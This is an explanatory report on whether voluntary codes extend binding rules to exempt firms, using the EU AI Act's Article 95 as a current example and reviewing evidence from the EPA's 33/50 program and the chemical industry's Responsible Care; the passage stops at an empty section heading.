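# Do Voluntary Codes Extend Binding Standards to Unregulated Firms in Practice?

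## Voluntary codes, binding rules and how their effect is measured

A voluntary code is a set of commitments that a firm may accept or decline. Governments, trade associations and standards bodies write such codes, often because a binding standard (a legal requirement that the firms in its scope must meet or face a penalty) reaches only some of the firms that cause a problem. The sponsors hope that out-of-scope firms, which the law does not cover, will follow the requirement anyway. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from environmental policy.

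The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, is a current example. It bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. Providers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on matters such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the starting dates as December 2027 for uses like these and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. Systems that are neither banned nor high-risk do not have to meet these requirements, but under the Act's *Article 95* the Commission and the member states must encourage codes through which their providers voluntarily adopt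 some or all of them. A company selling a spelling checker that followed such a code would voluntarily meet requirements that will be mandatory for a company selling CV-sorting software. The Act also puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products.

Voluntary programs are common. *Motivating Without Mandates*, a research review by Coglianese and Nash (2016), estimates that there are perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programs in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. They appeal to agencies, which can often set them up without going to the legislature, and to firms, which can look for the cheapest way to improve. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about $352 million on its voluntary programs in 2006, and critics worry that a code makes a problem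 look solved and so reduces the pressure on politicians to legislate.

### What "extension" can mean

Extending a rule by voluntary means can refer to three situations. Under an opt-in code, firms adopt a rule from which the law exempts them. Article 95 of the AI Act provides for codes of this type. Under a beyond-compliance code, the sponsor asks firms that are already regulated to do more than the law requires. Under a gap-filling code, firms follow a rule on conduct that no binding standard yet governs for anyone.

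The best-studied codes are mostly beyond-compliance ones. They include the EPA's 33/50 program, which from 1991 asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals; Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code; and ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. The 33/50 program is also partly gap-filling, since Coglianese and Nash count it among the early programs aimed at releases that no rule yet covered. None of these codes chiefly asked exempt firms to obey a rule written for others, so their results only partly answer the opt-in question.

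How far findings from beyond-compliance codes apply to opt-in codes depends on why firms joined. Coglianese and Nash report that companies that joined American programs tended to be larger, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation than those that stayed out. Such firms gain much more from an agency's goodwill than firms that no agency inspects, which suggests that fewer firms will join opt-in codes. But a firm that no regulator has ever pressed may still have cheap improvements to make, so each one that joins might change more. Evidence from beyond-compliance codes cannot settle which of these effects matters more, so each later section on a particular code identifies its type.

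### Who joins, and who only appears to

Uptake is the share of invited or eligible firms that join a code. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters of toxic chemicals to join its Tox-Minus program, and 44 accepted, which is a high uptake. By comparison, Performance Track, for years the EPA's flagship voluntary program, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of a potential pool of hundreds of thousands of facilities.

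A code with low uptake can still have a large effect, because firms differ so much in size. Coverage is the share of the harm, or of the activity at issue, that the joining firms account for. If a few very large polluters join and a thousand workshops decline, uptake is tiny but coverage may exceed half.

Free riding and adverse selection both work against a voluntary code. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, define free riding as benefiting from another's actions without sharing the cost. For example, a better reputation for the chemical industry helps every chemical company, including those that spent nothing on it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain adverse selection: if a sponsor cannot keep poor performers out, they may join to disguise their poor performance. They also describe a related danger, moral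 hazard, in which a firm adopts the outward form of the code but shirks the effort. Members then all look alike from outside, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". The EPA's inspector general found that some members of Performance Track, a program meant for environmental leaders, exceeded their sector's average in both legal violations and toxic releases.

Greenwashing means claiming credit for a code without changing conduct to match it, and the term applies to AI commitments as well as environmental ones. It differs from adverse selection, which concerns who joins. A dirty plant that joins and then cleans up is not greenwashing, and it may be the most valuable member a code can have because it has the most to cut.

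Sponsors can guard against shirking directly through third-party certification, in which an independent auditor checks that a firm does what the code requires. Potoski and Prakash (2005) conjecture that the compulsory outside audits of ISO 14001 curb deliberate shirking because members have to meet the standard. However, certification covers only what the code requires. If a code requires a management system, the auditor can certify that system but is not asked to check whether the firm pollutes a river.

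Pressure can also come from a regulatory threat, a credible prospect that a binding rule will follow if the voluntary code fails. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a European Commission survey in which roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. This threat complicates measurement because it also applies to firms that decline to join.

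### The arithmetic of a code's effect

Coglianese and Nash, using a framework from Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, treat a program's effectiveness as the number of firms that join combined with the average effect on each. Counting firms misleads when a few of them do most of the harm, so coverage is the better multiplier. The average effect must also be an additional effect: the improvement that joining caused, beyond what the same firms would have done without the code. Put together:

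sector-wide effect = coverage × (improvement of joiners − improvement they would have made anyway) + any effect on firms that did not join

An invented case shows how much the subtraction matters. A sector of 1,000 firms emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Fifty firms join a code, an uptake of 5%, but they are the largest and emit 60 of the 100 tonnes, so coverage is 60%. Over five years they cut their emissions by 30%, from 60 tonnes to 42. New equipment would have brought them down by 20% in any case, to 48 tonnes. The code therefore removed the 6 tonnes between 48 and 42:

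60% × (30% − 20%) = 6% of the sector's emissions

The sponsor could truthfully announce that members had cut their pollution by 30%. An evaluator who accounted for coverage but not for the new equipment would calculate 18%. If firms outside the code copied members' methods and emitted 2 tonnes less as a result, the code's total effect would rise from 6% to 8%.

Sponsors tend to report the change since some reference year, which is the easiest figure to get. Harrison describes how this figure can mislead in ARET, a Canadian program launched in 1994 to reduce toxic discharges. Each plant could choose any year after 1987 as its reference, including one in which its discharges had been unusually high. By the end of 1998 members had reported a cut of 67%, but according to the program's own figures, roughly half of that came before the launch.

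The formula requires a harder comparison, with "business as usual", or what the same firms would have done without the code. Harrison adds a still more demanding standard, which is what would have happened if the government had chosen a different policy. For opt-in codes, the obvious alternative is a law extending the rule to the exempt firms. A code with a real additional effect may still achieve much less than such a law would have.

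### Estimating what joiners would have done anyway

Researchers cannot observe the same firm both inside and outside a code at the same time, so they need a stand-in for how a member would have behaved had it not joined. The natural stand-in, firms that did not join, is flawed by self-selection because firms that join already differ from those that do not.

Self-selection can make a code look more or less effective than it is. A company that already plans to cut its emissions may sign up to get credit for the cuts, which makes the code look more effective. Mexico's Clean Industry Program may show the reverse. Plants that joined voluntarily hired an outside auditor to find their breaches of environmental law, agreed with the government on a plan to fix them, and in return received a certificate and two years free of inspection. The program helped plants obey rules that already applied to them,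 so it did not extend those rules to unregulated firms. After the two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined, but this may have been an improvement, because the program had attracted larger and dirtier plants that had been fined before. Harrison judges that overstating a program's effect is the likelier error where it offers no subsidy and firms that have already paid for their improvements are free to join. Most programs that ask only for a pledge meet both conditions.

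One remedy is to choose the comparison firms carefully. Three EPA economists, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2013), did this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, a working draft on Ohio's Tox-Minus program. They used plants' traits from before the program to estimate each plant's probability of joining, then matched each joiner with a non-joiner that had a similar probability. The matched plants are similar in the traits the economists measured, but they may still differ in unrecorded ones, such as whether the manager cares about pollution.

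Matching works better when combined with a before-and-after comparison of both groups, which economists call difference-in-differences. If joiners' emissions fall from 100 to 70 while their matches' emissions fall from 100 to 80, the declines are 30 and 20, and the difference, 10, is the estimated effect of joining. This removes any fixed gap between the groups and the effect of anything that moved both equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the code. A joiner that had already ordered cleaner equipment would violate that assumption.

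To correct for self-selection, researchers model the decision to join as well as the pollution, and allow for the chance that some unrecorded trait drives both. For example, *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work* (Sam, Innes and Khanna, 2006) first estimates which of 107 large American firms would enter 33/50, from influences such as closeness to consumers and the risk of a boycott, and then estimates releases with a correction for the firms' choice to enter. The correction is most convincing when researchers can find something that pushed firms to join but did not itself affect their emissions, such as membership of a trade association years before it wrote a code. Researchers can usually dispute whether that factor affected emissions in some other way, and two competent teams can reach different answers from the same records.

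All of these methods compare joiners with non-joiners, so they give wrong results if the code also changes what non-joiners do. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, point out that because useful information spreads, even a successful program may show no gap between members and others after its early phases. Lange (2008) examined C2P2, a partnership on reusing coal ash, which looks unsuccessful by the traditional comparison but successful once such spillovers are counted. In Ohio, Griffiths and colleagues found that an invitation alone seemed to lower a plant's emissions, whether or not it joined. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, conclude that standard techniques do not measure a program's impact accurately when there are spillovers. Coglianese and Nash, by contrast, regard spillovers as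 weak at best and leave them aside.

A finding of "no difference" between members and outsiders is therefore ambiguous, because the code may have had no effect or may have changed every firm's behaviour. Timing can help: a gap that opens early and then closes is consistent with outsiders learning from members. It is also consistent with a regulatory threat, where members act first and the rest follow because they expect a law. In that case, much of the change is due to the threat.

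Other laws also make effects hard to attribute. On-site releases reported to Canada's mandatory pollutant register fell by 37% between 1993 and 1998 among plants that reported throughout. Many observers credited publicity for the fall. Harrison and Werner Antweiler excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new discharge rules in those years, and a Quebec plant that had changed its process after enforcement action. Releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7%.

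### Why legally required data are worth more

Every term in the formula depends on data about pollution, or whatever else the code is meant to change, and voluntary codes often produce none. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

Figures that members choose to report can be worse than no figures. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the greenhouse gas cuts that companies reported to a voluntary US Department of Energy registry with the companies' actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. Kim and Lyon attribute this to highly selective reporting. A company can report selectively without making a false statement, by listing the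 projects that cut emissions and leaving out the plants where emissions rose.

A legal duty to report makes selective reporting harder, because the firm does not choose whether to file or which of the listed substances to include. It also yields figures for firms that never joined, which are needed as a comparison group. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used the Toxics Release Inventory, the US register of mandatory reports, to avoid the bias they expected in voluntary disclosures. The smoke screen that King and Lenox describe lasts only as long as outsiders cannot judge members' performance for themselves.

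Legally required data also have faults. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, regulators do little checking, and a company can reclassify a waste stream so that it no longer has to report it. The measured trend can also depend on the unit used. Total on-site releases on the Canadian register fell by 30% by weight from 1993 to 1998, but Harrison and Antweiler found a 9% rise when they weighted each substance by its toxicity.

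The greater difficulty with opt-in codes is that such data may not exist. A law that exempts a firm from a standard often exempts it from reporting against that standard too, so researchers may know least about the firms whose conduct the code is supposed to change. A sponsor can fill this gap by collecting data from both members and non-members before the code starts. Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the EPA never gathered data on trends among non-members of its Performance Track program, so it could never show that the program had led to any improvement that companies would not have made anyway.

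## The EPA 33/50 program, 1991 to 1995

The EPA launched 33/50 in 1991 as its first voluntary program and closed it in 1995. The goal was to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Solvents and other organic chemicals, such as toluene, xylenes and benzene, made up about nine tenths of the weight of these releases. The rest was cyanides and metals such as lead, mercury and cadmium. The law already required both members and non-members to report their plants' releases of all 17 chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) every year, so the program did not have the data gap that spoiled Performance Track.

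The EPA wanted to find out whether a partnership with industry could bring cuts faster than regulation alone. It wrote to the chief executives of companies whose plants had reported any of the 17 chemicals and asked for a pledge. Each company set its own target and timetable. Some chose a different reference year, tied the target to their output or promised to make an effort without giving a number. A company could miss its target or leave the program without penalty. The EPA offered participants technical advice, a mention in its reports, a certificate for joining and another for very large cuts. The publicity was probably not worth much. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, remark that even a researcher had to make an effort to obtain the members' names.

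The program mainly asked companies to do more than the law required of them, so it provides little evidence about exempt companies, but it can show whether a pledge without penalties changes conduct at all.

### A small membership with most of the pollution

The EPA's final record of the program (EPA, 1999) counts 10,167 eligible companies, of which 1,294 (13%) joined. The agency never contacted 2,612 of the eligible companies. About 17% of the 7,555 it did contact joined.

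The EPA put most of its effort into the largest emitters, which it called the "top 600", although mergers and better mailing lists had reduced their number to 509. These companies received the first letters, in March 1991, and the most follow-up. Some 64% of them (328) joined, compared with fewer than 14% of the smaller companies the EPA contacted. Those 328 companies were about 3% of all eligible companies but accounted for 54% of the 1988 releases. Members as a whole accounted for 62%, nearly five times their share of eligible companies.

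The coverage figure may overstate participation, because the EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, matched the membership list to individual plants. The 1,268 member companies they could trace owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those plants had made their own commitment. Later studies differ partly because they do not all treat the other 4,799 the same way.

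### What the EPA's own tables show

By the EPA's measure, the program met its goal of halving releases of the 17 chemicals a year early. Releases, including waste that plants sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994 and 672 million in 1995. The agency was able to compare pledges with results for 779 companies, and 593 of them had met their pledges. Together the 779 had pledged to cut 370 million pounds and had cut 507 million. From 1988 to 1995, members' releases fell by 64% and non-members' by 40%.

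These figures depend heavily on starting the count in 1988. The first letters went out in March 1991, but by the end of 1990 the 779 companies had already cut 164 million pounds, 44% of what they went on to pledge. After 1990 they cut another 343 million pounds, less than the 370 million they had pledged. The EPA had chosen 1988 as the baseline, so no company broke its word by using it, but a company could sign in 1991 and meet part of its pledge with cuts it had made before it heard of the program. In 1991, the year of the main invitations, national releases were already 32% below their 1988 level, one point short of the goal for 1992.

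The 186 companies that missed their pledges had promised to cut releases by 54 million pounds but cut them by 14 million, all before 1991. Their releases rose by 1% from 1990 to 1995. The EPA gave companies a certificate when they joined, so these members received some credit in advance for cuts they did not make. Some may have tried and failed, but as a group they fit the definition of greenwashing.

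Members' releases were also falling faster than non-members' before the program existed. The average yearly declines, calculated from the EPA's totals, were as follows.

| | 1988–1990 (before) | 1990–1995 (during) | 1995–1996 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Non-members | 3.6% | 8.5% | 11.0% |

Members and non-members both made cuts faster after 1990, and non-members sped up slightly more. Members cut 55% from 1990 to 1995 and non-members cut 36%, so a simple comparison puts the program's effect at 19 percentage points. Assuming that members would have kept their existing lead without the program reduces the estimate to zero. Much of the dispute among economists is about which of these comparisons to use, though their methods are more careful.

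Two years of early reports are weak evidence of a trend, and a single state can shift it. In Utah, members' releases rose from 5.6 million pounds in 1988 to 37 million in 1990, then fell to 3 million by 1995. Without Utah, members' cut before the program rises from 20% to 24% and their cut during it falls from 55% to 53%, which makes the program look a little weaker still.

Other rules also covered some of the same chemicals. The United States was ending production of carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane by January 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. The two made up about 14% of the 1988 releases, and trichloroethane alone accounted for a fifth of the total reduction up to 1996. The EPA points out that releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by 50% from 1988 to 1995, so the phase-out does not explain all of the decline.

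The most favourable evidence for the program in the EPA's tables comes from comparing chemicals instead of companies. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the 15 other targeted chemicals fell by 40%, while releases of TRI chemicals outside the program fell by 25%. The program may not have caused the difference, because the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act classed the same chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and companies expected technology standards to follow. Bi and Khanna note that this gave some companies a reason to cut early in any case. Members and non-members faced the same regulatory threat, which may be why both groups cut releases faster.

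### Why economists disagree about the effect

Economists have tried to estimate what members would have done without the program, and their findings range from no additional effect to a cut of as much as 66%. Madhu Khanna, then at the University of Illinois, co-wrote studies that find an effect. Neha Khanna of Binghamton University and Martina Vidovic wrote two studies that find none.

In an early study of the chemical industry from 1989 to 1993, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) concluded that joining had significantly reduced releases. Innes and Sam put the size of that effect at under 19%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied a wider set of industries from 1991 to 1995. They found that the effect vanished once they allowed for the cuts that companies had made before the program and for year-to-year changes common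 to all companies. As described above, companies whose releases were already falling fast tended to join. If that earlier fall predicts the later one, little of the later fall can be attributed to the program.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) changed the measure used in earlier studies by leaving out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and weighting the remaining releases by their danger to health, since a pound of cadmium and a pound of toluene do not do the same harm. The program's effect varied by industry and by whether the chemicals went into air, water or land, and there was no reduction in several key industries. Because the program set its goals in pounds, a company could meet its pledge by cutting its heaviest waste stream and leaving a more dangerous one alone. National releases of the metals and cyanides did fall less than those of the organic chemicals from 1990 to 1995, by 30% compared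 with nearly 50%.

#### The large estimate of Innes and Sam

Innes and Sam estimated a much larger effect than Khanna and Damon did. They followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995 and weighted their releases by toxicity. They corrected for self-selection by modelling each company's decision to join as well as its releases. Like Vidovic and Khanna, they also allowed for changes that affected all companies in a given year. In the version that their statistical tests favoured, joining had lowered a company's yearly releases by about 0.41 million weighted pounds by 1995, or just over 45% of the 0.90 million that the average member released in 1990. Between 70% and 85% of that reduction came in 1992, the first year in which they measured an effect.

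Innes and Sam's estimate that the program caused a 45% fall in releases is hard to reconcile with the EPA's raw totals, which show members' releases falling by 55% from 1990 to 1995. If the estimate is right, members would have cut releases by only about 10% without the program, while non-members cut theirs by 36%. The comparison is loose, because Innes and Sam used toxicity weights and a sample of larger companies, but it suggests that their estimate is at the high end of what is plausible.

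The sudden drop in releases in the first year has two possible explanations. Companies may have made easy changes soon after joining, such as replacing a cleaning solvent, and then had no easy cuts left. Or they may have joined with projects already under way. Innes and Sam have some evidence against the second explanation. In their sample, members had cut their releases by 18.5% from 1988 to 1990, and non-members by 35.5%. In the EPA's totals for all companies, however, members had made the larger cuts, 20.5% compared with 7.1% for non-members. The sample is therefore not typical in its early cuts, which matter most for judging self-selection.

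#### Counting plants instead of companies

In their later study, Vidovic and Khanna compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not, all belonging to 197 member companies. They reasoned that because the EPA praised companies, a plant gained nothing for itself by committing, so any effect would be that of a pledge with no reward attached. They controlled for each plant's releases in the previous year, because pollution changes slowly, and used the predicted probability of committing in place of the actual decision. They found no significant effect. The raw cuts from 1991 to 1995 were also similar, at 46% for the committed plants and 43% for the others.

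Comparing committed with uncommitted plants tests a narrower question than whether the program worked. If a chief executive's pledge led managers to cut releases at every plant, the 1,908 uncommitted plants were responding to the program too, and the comparison would miss its effect. Vidovic and Khanna accept part of this point, noting that a member with no committed plant would still have had to cut releases somewhere to meet its pledge. Their sample also has only 126 committed plants, all owned by publicly traded companies. In the EPA's full records, the gap between committed and uncommitted plants of member companies was wider, at 52% against 40%.

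Bi and Khanna's 2008 conference draft covers 12,463 plants from 1988 to 1995, whether or not their owners had joined, and counts only the plants committed to the program as members. Releases fell at a yearly rate 35% higher at those plants than at the others, after corrections for self-selection and earlier trends, and the effect held for the 15 chemicals that do not damage the ozone layer. The effect came from plants that joined in 1991. Plants that joined later did no better than plants that never joined. Bi and Khanna had predicted this, reasoning that latecomers could benefit from the program's reputation without much effort.

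The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also reports significantly faster reductions at member plants. The effect weakens when Bi and Khanna count every plant of a member company as a member. They see this as one reason earlier studies gave mixed answers, since counting thousands of uncommitted plants as members dilutes any effect at the committed ones. Another possible explanation is that companies named plants where they already planned to cut, in which case plant-level data would show a strong effect that the program did not cause. Bi and Khanna's statistical correction is meant to remove this kind of selection, but it may not remove all of it.

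Some of the effect may also have come from changes in how firms were managed. Sam, Innes and Madhu Khanna found that, among large American firms, members were more likely to adopt total quality environmental management, a method of tracing pollution to faults in a company's processes. Bi and Khanna report that this reduced pollution further, beyond the direct effect of membership.

#### What the estimates imply for total pollution

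Multiplying coverage by additional effect gives a rough estimate of how much the program reduced total releases. Member companies accounted for 59% of releases in 1990. With Innes and Sam's effect of 45%, the program would have removed about 26% of all releases of the 17 chemicals. Khanna and Damon's upper limit of 19% gives about 11%, if their chemical-industry finding held elsewhere. Vidovic and Khanna's results give roughly zero. Actual releases fell by 47% from 1990 to 1995, so even the largest of these estimates leaves more than two fifths of the fall to other causes.

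The sum leaves out any effect on non-members. The EPA made its advice on preventing pollution available to everyone, and Zhou and colleagues cite the spread of such information as one way a program can affect companies outside it. If some of the non-members' 36% cut came from that advice, every study that compares members with them understates the program's effect. Nobody has shown how large this effect was in 33/50, and the hazardous pollutant list explains the non-members' cut at least as well.

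On balance the evidence favours a modest additional effect, mostly from plants that joined in the first year. Large companies dominated the first invitations, so coverage mattered more than the 13% uptake suggests. The case for no effect rests on two studies. The result of one depends on how it treats earlier trends, and the other compares plants under the same management. For the effect to have been very large, members must have been far less inclined to cut than their neighbours, but they had been cutting faster before 1991.

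### Inspections as an unofficial reward

It is not obvious why 1,294 companies joined if publicity was worth little and nobody faced a penalty. Innes and Sam tested several motives on 325 companies, about half of which had joined in 1991. Members had much more contact with regulators in 1989 and 1990. Their plants received an average of 13 Clean Air Act inspections per company, against fewer than 3 for non-members, and 42% of members faced an enforcement action, against 10% of non-members. Size explains part of this gap, since members had about 34,000 employees on average and non-members 5,000. With size, releases and industry held constant, an enforcement action in those two years still raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

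Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had more members per head. Innes and Sam suggest that these companies wanted to prevent tighter rules. In their fullest model, companies in industries that consumer groups had targeted for boycotts also joined more often, although no company in the sample had been boycotted itself.

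Companies did not join to win customers who care about the environment, since those that sell directly to the public were no more likely to join than others. Earlier studies, including Khanna and Damon's, had found that closeness to consumers did encourage joining. Innes and Sam attribute the difference to those studies' failure to account for boycotts and the wish to forestall regulation. This matters to anyone designing a code, because a public badge works only if customers notice it.

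Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership in the program had reduced inspections at a plant by about 37%, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. These estimates control for the plant's lower releases, which reduced inspections by roughly another 6%. The EPA had told companies in 1992 that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning members would get no relief from normal enforcement and non-members no extra scrutiny. Innes and Sam conclude that regulators implicitly rewarded members anyway, and that companies joined partly because they expected this.

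The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 37% comes from a model of the number of inspections, while a model of whether a plant was inspected at all in a given year gives 26%. In the raw data, the average number of inspections per plant rose by the same small amount for members and non-members. Innes and Sam explain this by noting that member companies were larger and so likely to attract more of the extra inspections in those years. The raw share of plants inspected at least once a year is consistent with their result, falling from 32% to 30% for members and rising from 25% to 28% for non-members. Enforcement actions became more common for both groups, but the increase was smaller for members.

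The EPA's statement and the statistics may be consistent. The counts include state as well as federal inspections, and even without a secret policy, an inspector with a limited budget might reasonably skip a plant whose owner had just filed a plan to cut its emissions. But fewer inspections are a reward only to a company that expects to be inspected. If that reward was the main thing that drew companies into 33/50, a similar code would have much less to offer firms that the law exempts, unless its sponsor could find another benefit.

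The finding could also help explain Vidovic and Khanna's null result. They treated member companies' uncommitted plants as outside the program, with no reward to earn. Innes and Sam measured membership by company and found that members' plants received fewer inspections on average. If inspectors also went easier on a company's uncommitted plants, its managers had a reason to reduce releases at all of its plants, and comparing committed with uncommitted plants would show little difference.

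### Treating waste or preventing it

The EPA wanted companies to stop creating toxic waste, not only to keep it out of the air and water. Under the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, it ranked reducing waste at the source first, followed by recycling, burning for energy and treatment, with release or disposal as the last resort. Some members followed the spirit of this ranking. Eaton, a manufacturer, set out to replace the chlorinated solvent it used to degrease metal parts and to switch from solvent-based paints to powder coating. Eastman Kodak could not find a substitute for its solvent, dichloromethane, so it changed its processes and equipment instead. But the program gave companies equal credit for every pound they kept out of the environment, whatever method they used.

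Judging by national totals, plants probably reduced releases more often by treating waste than by generating less of it. From 1991 to 1995, they cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 309 million pounds and increased the amount they treated by 257 million. The total quantity of these chemicals in their waste, before any recycling, treatment or release, fell by less than 2%, from 5.6 to 5.5 billion pounds. The EPA concluded that plants had achieved the cuts largely through more treatment. Over the same period, the share of plants' reports on these chemicals that mentioned any effort to reduce waste at the source fell from 33% to 29%, though it stayed well above the share for other chemicals. These totals combine members and non-members, so they don't isolate the effect of joining the program.

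McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, separated the two groups. They followed about 12,000 plants from 1991 to 2013 and estimated how much a parent company's membership changed the chance that a plant would use each method. To deal with self-selection, they relied on the EPA's first round of letters. Being among the "top 600" made a company more likely to join, and they assume that, given the company's 1990 emissions, it did not otherwise affect how its plants dealt with waste. While the program ran, membership made a plant 9 percentage points more likely to reduce waste of the targeted chemicals at the source and 35 points more likely to treat such waste.

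From 1996 to 2004 members were 5 points less likely than comparable plants to take steps at the source, and from 2005 to 2013 there was no clear difference. The effect on treatment lasted, at 31 points in the first period and 24 in the second. Treatment equipment lasts for years, and a company that has paid for it has little reason to switch it off when a program ends. Finding cleaner processes takes new effort every year, and companies seem to have stopped making that effort when the EPA stopped asking for it.

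These estimates need some caution because, as McGuire and colleagues acknowledge, the TRI held no data on such practices before 1991, so nobody can check whether members already treated more of their waste before they joined. The EPA also sent its first letters to the heaviest polluters, whose plants may have been more likely to have treatment equipment for reasons that controlling for total emissions does not capture. The contrast between the two methods is more convincing than the size of either effect, because any general difference between members and non-members should have raised both effects.

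Whether members' lower releases outlasted the program is less settled. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, used a larger panel of about 20,000 plants and found that membership reduced toxicity-weighted releases by as much as 66% during the program and by a further 20% to 30% between 1996 and 2013. Members' releases of chemicals that 33/50 had never targeted also fell, by up to 27% during the program and by up to 60% afterwards. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a spillover, in which habits companies learned on the 17 targeted chemicals spread to the rest. But an effect that grows after a program ends, on chemicals outside its scope, could equally mean that members were improving for reasons unrelated to the program.

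Other evidence suggests that the effect faded quickly. According to McGuire and colleagues, Bi and Khanna's 2012 study found no effect on releases in the years immediately after the program closed. The EPA's totals are consistent with this, since non-members cut their releases at least as fast as members from 1995 to 1996. Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Carmen Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that membership had reduced environmental patent filings after 1995. One possible reason is that companies with a deadline four years away spent their money on equipment they could buy at once and had less left for research.

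## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry began writing its own code more than a decade before the EPA launched 33/50. Its large companies had learned that the public did not tell them apart. A Dow Canada survey around its plants in the early 1980s found that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by their opinion of the industry. As Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop recount in *Responsible Care* (2004), Dow and several other producers concluded that they could repair their reputation only by acting together.

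In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association issued a one-page policy statement on what it called Responsible Care, which members could choose to sign. Some held back, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had been careful enough. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and that year the association made the commitment a condition of membership. It hoped to prevent the kind of regulation that was growing in the United States, so the threat of regulation motivated the program from early on.

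The US trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, took up the idea in 1988, and its members ratified the program in October 1989. Every member had to adopt it. The association moved quickly because the industry's public standing was declining. In its polls, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of the program.

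### What members had to do

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", meaning responsibility for how suppliers and customers handle a chemical. They set no targets for results. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

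Responsible Care mainly asks firms to do more than the law requires, though at first it also filled gaps in regulation. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, preliminary draft) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the program's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so if the program was meant to hold off regulation, it did not do so for long.

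For most of the 1990s, nobody outside a company had to check whether it followed the codes. Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who compiled the totals knew how any single company was doing. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason for this leniency was antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish each other.

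Responsible Care required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. To test this, the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, telephoned 192 members' facilities in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

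By then the association had added an optional review called management systems verification. A team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, interviewed staff and walked round the plant. The team checked, for instance, that the company had a written plan for a transport accident, but did not judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half of the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

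Members changed some of their practices despite weak checking. Howard and colleagues, whose work Nash summarises, interviewed 16 mid-sized members in 1995. Some said the program had made little difference or that they used it mostly for publicity, while others had reorganised their environmental work around it. Nearly all were doing more with their local communities, and all 16 had started to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals.

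Those audits are the best evidence that Responsible Care reached firms outside its own membership. Chemical distributors did not belong to the manufacturers' association, but they depended on its members for supplies. Because distributors faced a different audit from every manufacturer, their association wrote its own code in 1991 and later made outside verification compulsory. A distributor that refused could lose its supplier, a stronger penalty than any the manufacturers imposed on each other.

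### Who the members were

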